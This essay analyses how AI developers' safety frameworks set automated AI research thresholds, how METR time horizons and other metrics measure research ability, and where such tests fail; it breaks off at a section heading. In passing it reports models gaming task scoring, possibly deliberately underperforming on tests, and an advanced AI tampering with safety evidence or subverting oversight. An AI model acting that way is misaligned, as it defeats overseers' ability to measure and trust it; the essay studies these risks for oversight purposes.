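# Using the last measurable AI research threshold as the trigger for the strongest safeguards

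## Why safety frameworks stop at automated AI research

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer sets out in advance which abilities would make its models dangerous and what it will do once a model has them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. OpenAI, Google and Meta also have their own. Each company can revise its framework, and Anthropic's had reached its ninth version by July 2026.

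The basic unit of a safety framework is the capability threshold, a level of AI ability, named in advance, at which the developer has said it will add safeguards. A threshold and its safeguards together make a tier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) shows how the two are connected. Anthropic first ran a preliminary check of whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. The model met this condition if its test results showed a gain equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms), or if six months of finetuning and similar refinements had accumulated since the last full testing. Anthropic then tested the model fully and had to show that it was unlikely to reach the threshold. If Anthropic could not show this, it treated the model as having crossed the threshold and added safeguards.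 These were deployment measures, which limit what people can get the model to do, and security measures, which protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI determined that a model had reached its highest risk threshold and strengthened its safeguards, though the threshold was for cybersecurity rather than AI research. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave preliminary evidence that the upcoming model, Astra, might meet this threshold, called "Critical". OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and made a new monitoring system mandatory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20% more computing power, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path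 to Astra*, on 1 September, that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It classified Astra as Critical and set stronger safeguards for its release.

### Why AI research gets a threshold of its own

Most thresholds describe a harm that somebody could do with the model, such as building a pathogen or breaking into a power grid. AI research harms nobody directly. The worry is that a model that does AI research helps to make better models, which are then better at AI research (recursive self-improvement), and each round brings every other threshold closer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that AI research alone could speed up progress until all the other threats on the company's list "develop very quickly". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that new risks,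 including risks to human control of the system itself, could then arrive faster than the company's oversight practices can identify them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, focuses on theft, because somebody with a stolen model that can do AI research and enough computing power could quickly reach abilities well beyond those behind Google's other thresholds.

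Anthropic also warns that by the time AI can do this work, it may be doing much of the research the company uses to assess the risks of its own models. It may also be good enough at deception to tamper with the evidence.

The AI research threshold also differs from the others because developers want the capability it measures. No developer wants its model to be able to design a pathogen, but developers do want automated research. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists building an automated AI researcher under the first of the company's three main goals. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its AI agents already do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. OpenAI therefore intends to cross an AI research threshold, and most of the threshold's value lies in the rule for crossing it.

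### The definitions side by side

| Developer and threshold | Ability that defines it | Safeguards attached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (March 2025, since replaced) | Fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Security against non-state thieves, plus a written case that the company has dealt with the risks of misaligned goals |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (March 2025, since replaced) | Dramatically accelerates the rate of effective scaling | At least security against state-level thieves, and probably another written case |
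| Anthropic, automated R&D (July 2026) | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | A company plan of security research, logging, alignment checks and reviewed risk reports; stricter measures as advice to the whole industry |
| OpenAI, High | Worth as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard |
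| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Google has used it to speed up AI development, and progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates | Security level 3 on the scale of the research organisation RAND |
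| Google, automation level 1 | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | RAND security level 4, if the whole field adopts it |

Anthropic has changed its wording the most. In March 2025 the company split its existing AI research threshold into the two in the first rows. In its running history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower one, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy and introduced a threshold for AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either a doubling of researchers' productivity or a doubling of the speed at which AI itself improves. Five weeks after the rewrite Anthropic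 explained that it had meant the second.

In the July 2026 version, Anthropic drops the reference years and compares the pace of progress with two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. The pace must be double both rates. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or more chips, accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to reinforce itself.

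AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate means achieving two years' growth in one. Anthropic's example starts with a year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling that rate of progress would produce a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain in one year, rather than an 18-fold gain. In general, if effective compute normally grows by a factor *g* each year, the threshold is growth by a factor of *g*² in a year. This is much more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

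OpenAI set its bar higher still. Its Critical level requires a generational improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to its model o3, in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, with that speed sustained for several months. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline, five times the normal pace for a full year would be a gain of 9⁵, or roughly 59,000 times. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, fairly, because nobody can confirm that the speed has lasted several months until those months have passed. The superhuman research scientist is meant to be the leading indicator that gives warning.

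Anthropic's threshold avoids the delay because it counts a doubling that the company observes *or expects*. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended share prospectus of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Google puts no number on "substantially", so its acceleration level is the least precise of the group. With most dangers, a developer has to worry that outsiders will put more effort than its own testers did into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. But Google does not expect any other group to try significantly harder than it does at machine learning research, so it may judge these two levels partly by how much AI is speeding up its own work.

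Not all frameworks use this kind of threshold. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the abilities that would contribute to them. Its three areas are chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control, with no separate area for automated AI research.

### What lies above the top level

Anthropic's automated R&D threshold, OpenAI's Critical threshold and Google's automation level 1 are each the highest on their company's scale for AI research. This is partly because the companies describe ability in amounts of human labour, such as a junior researcher, a mid-career engineer, a team or the entire research staff, and there is no larger amount to name after the entire staff. OpenAI also refers to a "superhuman" agent, but does not specify how far beyond human ability it must be. Tests calibrated on human experts similarly lack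 a reference point beyond human ability.

Rates of progress have no such ceiling, and a company could set a threshold at tenfold as easily as at twofold. But a tier also needs safeguards, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not say which ones a developer would need at ten times the normal pace that it did not already need at two or five.

Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give highly specific details of the tests that will show whether a model has passed a threshold or the measures that will make it safe. It has mostly replaced numbered safety levels with a general requirement that developers make a strong argument for safety at the time. The one kind of extra threshold it suggests would sit below the present one, where measurement is easier, and would trigger milder versions of the same measures. It also will not promise to follow its recommendations for the industry unilaterally,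 because a developer that pauses while its rivals continue may leave the world less safe. As another approach, Anthropic intends to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, alongside its safeguards for individual models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

OpenAI's rule for the top of its scale is the bluntest of the three. Until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, it will "halt further development". OpenAI does not specify what it must show before development may continue. The framework gives an indirect reason for going no higher. OpenAI tracks a category of danger only if it can build or adopt tests that follow the danger closely. This criterion applies to categories, not to levels within them, but a level that nobody can test would fit badly with it. All of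 this may change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fits the systems the company is building.

Google comes closest to describing what lies beyond automated AI research. It calls for heavy security at that level because hostile actors might end up with "rapidly improving and potentially superhuman AI systems". But it defines no separate level for those systems, although the label "level 1" leaves room for a level 2. Google also requires less at its top level than OpenAI does. Google must judge its deployment safeguards adequate before it releases a model at that level or puts it to high-risk internal use. To develop the model further, it has to meet a security condition but does not have to make that judgment.

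### Three ways to deal with the gap

A developer could write the higher tiers anyway. The best argument for doing so is that a company that waits until it has a finished model will write the rule under pressure, with a large stake in what it says. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz already expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He wants companies to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing "should not count". Writing a tier down in advance at least makes any change to it visible. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to defining the tests for each level before training models at the level below. By 2025 its commitment on safeguards was to describe them "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before training or deploying a model that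 reaches the threshold.

OpenAI recently proposed something similar for the whole industry. As summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal would set agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each successive limit, and the limits would move as confidence in safety grows. The proposal does not yet specify the first limit or how a developer would pass it. Higher tiers usually have this problem, and until someone supplies a test for a tier, a developer can be above it without anyone being able to tell.

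The second course responds to this problem. If nobody can observe when the higher thresholds are crossed, rules attached to them will never take effect. The developer should therefore attach its strongest safeguards, up to a halt in development, to the last measurable threshold, meaning the highest one whose crossing people can still establish with reasonable reliability. Observing that crossing is the trigger that obliges the developer to act. Recursive self-improvement strengthens the argument. Once AI is speeding up AI research, AI can advance a great deal between rounds of tests, so the last clear measurement may also be the last one that comes early enough to act on.

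This strategy can be read as a combination of several proposals, most of them from the developers themselves. It takes its safeguard from OpenAI's halt clause, and the idea of preparing at one level for the systems that follow from Google's security recommendation. Anthropic's 2025 policy provides the rule that a model counts as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot show otherwise, and the option to skip a safety level when a threshold calls for it. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raises the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it nears recursive self-improvement.

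The strategy changes which threshold triggers the strongest safeguards. In OpenAI's framework, the halt belongs to Critical. High, one level down, brings security controls and an expectation that the company will by then have made real progress on its safety investments. Suppose that nobody can reliably test for a superhuman research scientist, and that the fivefold speed-up is visible only in hindsight. The framework's strongest rule would then depend on an observation that comes late or never. A supporter of the strategy would move the halt down to High, or to a new threshold between the two. The objection is that a model that works like a good engineering assistant may be a long way from dangerous, and halting there would give up a great deal for safety that nobody may need yet.

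A third option is to use a proxy, a countable quantity such as training compute, in place of a direct test of capability. A proxy does not depend on human experts as a yardstick, so it remains usable after models surpass them. A developer can also calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, which is earlier than any test of a finished model. Another candidate is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. OpenAI has published how its own perplexity scores changed over time and suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached one of OpenAI's proposed limits, so its plan combines the first and third options.

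Anthropic's early experience shows where a proxy can fail. Its 2023 policy called for a safety margin between the trigger and the level believed dangerous, and expressed it as a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic could measure that increase, but a year later it admitted that its techniques could not confidently predict what a model would be able to do after it, and that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the margin. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while abilities were rising smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need real predictions later.

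## How AI research ability is measured, and where measurement gives out

A developer can attach its strongest safeguards to the last measurable threshold only if someone knows which threshold that is. The best-known measure of AI research ability is the time horizon, which the nonprofit AI evaluator METR introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

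### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR first times people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it hires professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. When METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the time somebody took while checking that the task worked.

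METR then uses a small separate set of tasks for elicitation, which here means choosing a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps) and fixing failures unrelated to the model's ability. The model attempts each main task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring instead of doing the work, and rescore them where necessary. All this takes at least a week or two.

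The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR assumes that the model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as tasks get longer, which one can write as:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the length of a task, *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve finds the *h* and *β* that best match the results. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, which is why *h* is the 50% point. The same curve gives the horizon at other levels of reliability. For example, a model with an eight-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.7 reaches 80% success only on tasks of about two hours or less.

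An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so a model's chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

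METR also bases its task lengths on people new to a project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project would need less time. This is a limitation for an AI research threshold, because the researchers an automated system would replace know their projects very well. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

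### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled forecasting in January that the best model would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR, where Cotra works, had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

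The interval was so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. The fit needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. In January, METR (2026) had expanded its collection to 228 tasks, raising the number that were eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Once a model completes most of those, the 50% point lies near or beyond the end of the data, and a few lucky runs can move it by many hours. The human times for the longest tasks were also more likely to be guesses. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

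The replacement came on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results on a wider set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some tasks were far longer than the old ones, and some were more open-ended. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold growth a year, compared with less than fourfold at the earlier pace. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

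So the 16-hour limit applied to one collection of tasks, and METR raised it. But more than six months passed between the warning and the new results, long enough at the current pace for time horizons to more than triple.

Models did worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, although METR found them improving on hard-to-score tasks too. The likely cause is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards success. This works well when a program can check the answer and poorly when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research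 direction. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found that progress had sped up on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way.

These numbers are more reliable for the trend than for the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with an allowance for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's speed and another's would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could really be 7 hours or 37. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress, and a developer with a threshold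 at 16 hours could be wrong by that much, either way, about when it was crossed.

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in task length.

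A more basic complaint is that METR's kind of task overstates what models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the gap may arise because the estimates are extrapolations, not METR's own measurements. But if even a tenth of it is real, a developer that defined its threshold in benchmark hours would trigger its safeguards well before the model could do research of that length. Triggering them early is safer than triggering them late, but it could be expensive.

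### Tests of open-ended research

Most tests of AI research ability give the model a number to improve, such as the speed of a training run. Much of the work of research has no such number, including choosing a hypothesis, deciding what evidence would settle it and noticing when an approach has failed.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this part of the job with what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so an AI agent could not look up the findings. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when tables of data have changed in ways that could make a model's predictions from them less accurate. The agent had to answer each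 question and write its own paper. Researchers from the original team, who had spent months on the same problem, then graded that paper as they would a conference submission.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for rented chips. The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They debugged their machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. This surprised nine of the eleven people Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, who had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. But the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

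The agents fell short because of poor judgment. They started with their most ambitious ideas and dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent spent half of its model budget. Each could also send its draft to an AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. The reviewer identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and continuing the same research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, they saw nearly all the same failures.

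The sample is only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and newer models have come out since. The harder problem, which Kirgis and colleagues raise themselves, is that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of raising a known score. If most of it is raising known scores, AI could greatly speed up AI progress while still failing tests like these, and a developer that waited for AI to pass them would wait too long.

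In a narrower test, testers could ask a model to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it has not seen, and compare the gains from the two methods. As with the shadow evaluations, a discovery works as a test only until models learn about it, so testers need a steady supply of unpublished human research that is better than the models can produce. That supply will shrink as the models improve.

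For now, tests on real work still show clearly where models fall short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work tasks at Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

### Measuring automation inside a company

A test score does not show how much AI is changing a company's research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for developers to track alongside the usual tests. The table groups the main metrics by what they would show.

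| Metric | What it would show | Effort for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research tasks | Whether AI could automate the work | Low |
| Staff surveys | How much faster employees think AI makes them | Low |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | How ability compares under controlled conditions | Much higher |
| Researchers' use of their time | Which work people still do, including oversight | Moderate |
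| Headcount, use of computing power, share of spending that goes to capital | Whether machines are replacing staff | Fairly low |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions, lists of what AI may do without asking | How much control people have handed over | Fairly low |
| Incidents in which AI subverts oversight | Whether the need for oversight is growing | Moderate |
| Later checks on how well oversight worked | How many errors got past the reviewers | Highest |

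Chan and colleagues think no single metric is good enough, and suggest reading the metrics together. For example, AI making more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work is more worrying than either change alone.

Controlled comparisons are expensive, but unlike surveys, they don't rely on employees' estimates of their own speed, which may be wrong. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot comparison. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The pilot covers one task with an easily checked result. It measures the gain from one model to the next, so it does not show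 how much faster people are with AI than without it.

The method also counts human hours, which will become misleading as automation advances. If a person spends ten minutes giving instructions and an agent does the rest, the speed-up per human hour is enormous, even if the experiments take as long to run as before. The other measures have ceilings. Epoch AI has divided the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks, each scored from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. Once every task scores 5, a system that equals the staff and one that far exceeds them would get the same scores. Similarly, headcount cannot register further progress once there is nobody left to replace.

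Outsiders also see little of this evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

### Why tests fail above expert level

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, so it can only be measured with tasks that people can do. If nobody completes a task, METR has no successful times to average and someone has to guess. A guess may be good enough for a task that a person could clearly finish in a month, but it means very little for a task that no person could ever finish, and those are the tasks on which a superhuman researcher would stand out.

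Measuring research ability also requires graders who can recognise good work. Kirgis and colleagues could rely on their graders because the graders knew more about the question than the agent did. One grader called the agent's experiments and methods "bizarre". That work was bad, but research by a system that understood the problem much better than its grader might also look bizarre. Checking a result is often easier than discovering it, so graders can probably assess models somewhat more capable than themselves, though nobody knows how much more. Grading is unreliable even among peers. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

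AI might do the grading instead, but someone would still have to check the AI graders. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' AI reviewer rejected every draft. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well, and the result doesn't show that this one can tell good research from bad.

Long tasks are also slow and costly to prepare. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of specialist work, which costs $960,000 at $300 an hour, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. With 160-hour tasks, each about a working month, the total rises to 16,000 hours, or roughly eight years of one person's work. If the current trend continues, the best public models will go from 27-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks in a little over nine months. AI companies can easily afford the work, so time is the bigger obstacle. Timing a person on a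 month-long task takes at least a month, and doubling the length of the longest tasks keeps a test useful for only another 3.6 months.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests set a lower bound on a model's ability and never an upper bound. Even with perfect tasks and graders, testers would know only that a model that did not cheat can do at least as well as it did on the test, not how much better it could do. A result above the threshold therefore shows that the model has crossed it, but a result below the threshold does not show that the model is below it unless the testers can argue that the model's best performance is close to what they measured.

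A better scaffold can greatly increase a model's measured ability. Barnett and Thiergart cite a security test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When another team gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

Tests can underestimate a model's ability at any level, but the problem gets worse above expert level. For ordinary tasks, testers can train the model on good human examples and see whether its results improve. This also helps when a model deliberately underperforms. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can't do this for abilities people lack, because there are no examples to train on.

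A trigger that goes off when a model passes a test needs only a lower bound on the model's ability, which tests can supply. For this purpose a threshold, including the last one, can be measurable even if no test can show that a model lacks an ability. Anthropic's 2025 rule, which counted a model as having crossed the threshold unless the company could show otherwise, needs something like an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations can indicate the latest point at which a developer must act, but they object that this may already be too late, since dangerous abilities could arrive together with the warning signs or without them.

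### Ranking systems that are better than people

People can still measure some superhuman abilities. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and people measure the programs' strength by having them play one another. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the standard formula gives its expected score per game as 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 0.91. The formula works just as well between two programs that no human could beat, because the rules of chess decide who won. It is the same S-shaped curve that METR fits, with an opponent's rating in place of a task's length.

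In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a formal proof, can confirm a proof that no mathematician would have found. Some AI research results can also be checked even if no human could have produced them. Testers could time a script to see whether it runs faster, or give two superhuman systems the same chips and deadline and see which trains the better model. If frontier progress consists mostly of raising known scores, as Kirgis and colleagues think possible, the part of AI research that matters most may remain measurable for a long time.

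Testers can measure general ability with an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, according to Anthropic co-founder Clark, scores models on more than 40 benchmarks. Such an index can rank two models as long as some of its benchmarks still separate them, and testers can add harder benchmarks when the old ones no longer do.

But to set a safety threshold, a developer has to know which place in the order is dangerous, as well as the order itself. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has "no good y-axis", meaning no scale on which each extra point is the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature. Benchmarks show roughly which of two models is better but not by how much, so a small gain in score could reflect a very large gain in ability or almost none. Chess avoids this problem because only winning matters, and a difference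 in ratings translates directly into an expected score, but no formula translates points on an AI index into the chance that a model could run an AI laboratory. In Hong's results, for example, the two models at the top of Epoch's index were among those that failed to meet the standard for employees.

Suppose the best model scores 160 on some index and its developer has used it for a year without serious trouble. The next model scores 175, so it is almost certainly more capable. The developer can't work out from the scores whether the danger starts at 170, 200 or 400, because nobody has observed a model at those levels. Below expert level, people can judge the danger using what they know about human work. A developer knows roughly what its engineers can do in a year, and can consider what would follow if a model could do the same. But it has no experience of a researcher ten times better than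 its best one.

A ranking could still support a cruder rule that presumes any model ranked above the highest-ranked model known to be safe is dangerous until its developer shows otherwise. This rule would work at any level of ability, but every new leading model would trigger it, and the developer would then need evidence other than the ranking to show that the model is safe.

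## Which observation should set off the safeguards

A developer that ties its strongest safeguards to the last measurable threshold still has to choose what to watch: how capable its models are, how fast they are improving, or whether it can still show that they fall short of the threshold. The choice greatly affects the timing. At Anthropic, a rule based on whether the company could still show a shortfall would have gone off by the summer of 2026. The company's actual rule, based on the pace of progress, went off in November. A proposed rule based on a fixed level of ability would probably not go off until the end of 2027.

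### A time horizon of two months

In May 2026, a critic of OpenAI's framework proposed that developers halt when METR's 50% time horizon crosses two months, and that an independent body decide when that has happened. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher without AI needs to write a paper that NeurIPS will accept. The critic admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary and possibly too permissive, but cares more about having a concrete number in advance.

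The proposal grew out of a complaint about OpenAI's Critical level. The leading indicator for that level is a superhuman research scientist, but OpenAI names no benchmark or method for recognising one. By the time one exists, AI already does research better than the best people, which is late for a warning. The lagging indicator is a fivefold speed-up in generational improvements, sustained for several months. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one release with another or say how many months "several" means.

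The critic also doubts that anybody could measure a fivefold speed-up. Epoch AI's estimate of how long pre-training, the first stage of training, takes to double in efficiency has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range. Gains from later stages, such as reinforcement learning, are even harder to measure. The objection is slightly overstated, because a fivefold change is bigger than a threefold uncertainty and should show up eventually. It is a problem for Anthropic's lower bar, though, since a twofold change might never show up.

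OpenAI's framework also lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge for itself that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Outsiders also have little role in the measurement. In the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report OpenAI released with the model, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside group had tested.

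A fixed time horizon avoids several of these problems. It needs no baseline year, nobody has to work out how much of the progress came from AI, and an outside group already publishes the number. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, reaching two months of work, or about 320 hours, would take log₂(320/27) ≈ 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months. The critic had hoped for about two years from May 2026, so the trigger would go off several months earlier than that. The trigger also needs to define "two months", because if it meant calendar time, or about 1,460 hours, the same calculation would give almost 21 months.

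The number is also hard to measure precisely. The date could be off by about four months in either direction. ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, which would bring the date forward by one to two months. METR may also have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time itself, but nobody outside METR has the data to check.

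To measure a two-month time horizon, METR would need tasks that take humans longer than two months. Timing people on such tasks would take so long that METR would have to rely on experts' guesses about their length, so a two-month horizon may be above the last measurable threshold. Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty for AI, especially as tasks get longer. A rule that halts development at a single number goes against this advice.

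The comparison with a NeurIPS paper is also weak. METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks with checkable results, while a paper depends on the judgment that agents lacked in the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues. A model could reach two months on METR's tasks and still write papers that reviewers reject. It could also speed up AI research long before it reached two months, and this seems to have happened. METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October 2026, when the best public models had time horizons of no more than about 27 hours. Anthropic's internal models may well have been further along, but an outside body that tests only public models would not have seen that. If METR is right, the two-month trigger would go off more than a year after the speed-up it should warn about.

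### How much progress a rate trigger lets through

A rate-of-progress threshold measures the speed-up directly. Its main weakness is delay, because measuring a pace takes time. If progress runs at *r* times its ordinary pace for *m* months, the result is *r* × *m* months of ordinary progress. The table uses Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, in which effective compute grows ninefold.

| Pace | Time at that pace | Ordinary progress covered | Growth in effective compute |
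|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 months | 6 months | 3 times |
| 2 times | 6 months | 12 months | 9 times |
| 2 times | 12 months | 24 months | 81 times |
| 5 times | 3 months | 15 months | About 16 times |
| 5 times | 6 months | 30 months | 243 times |

If OpenAI's "several months" means six, AI will have made two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress by the time the lagging indicator is triggered. This assumes that the pace jumps from normal to five times normal overnight. If it instead climbs steadily over a year, it will average three times normal during that year, adding 36 months of progress to the 30, for a total of 66 months of progress in 18 months. There is also no particular reason for the pace to stop at five times normal.

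In the same scenario, the pace passes Anthropic's factor of 2 much earlier, after three months, when AI has made only four and a half months of progress at the ordinary rate. But Anthropic could not know at the time that the pace had doubled. If it waited for a full year at double pace, it would allow 24 months of ordinary progress, almost as much as OpenAI's rule allows in six months at five times the ordinary pace. The lower threshold therefore gives an early warning only if the company can detect a doubling quickly or act on one it expects.

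The lower number is a less reliable trigger. Ordinary progress is uneven, and one unusually large training run can produce a jump that fades when later models return to the trend. Such a jump might be mistaken for a twofold speed-up but is much less likely to be mistaken for a fivefold one.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

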